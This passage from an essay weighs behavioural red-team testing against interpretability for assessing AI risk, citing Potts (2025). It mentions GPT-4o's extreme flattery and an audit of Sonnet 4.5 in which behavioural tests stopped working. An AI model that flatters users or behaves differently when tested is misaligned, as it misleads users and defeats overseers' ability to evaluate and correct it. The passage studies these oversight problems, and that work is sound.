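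Behavioral tests can't prove absence either, but they don't depend on a dictionary, and testers can aim them directly at the behavior that matters. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would base near-term risk assessments mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make a model misbehave, with analyses of activations as support. Potts pointed out that people had noticed the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its behavior and that, as far as the public knew, no circuit had helped to explain or fix it. The later audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports interpretability better, because behavioral tests had stopped working in that case. Potts expected such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rose and conditions became more adversarial, and so wanted a serious long-term investment in interpretability.
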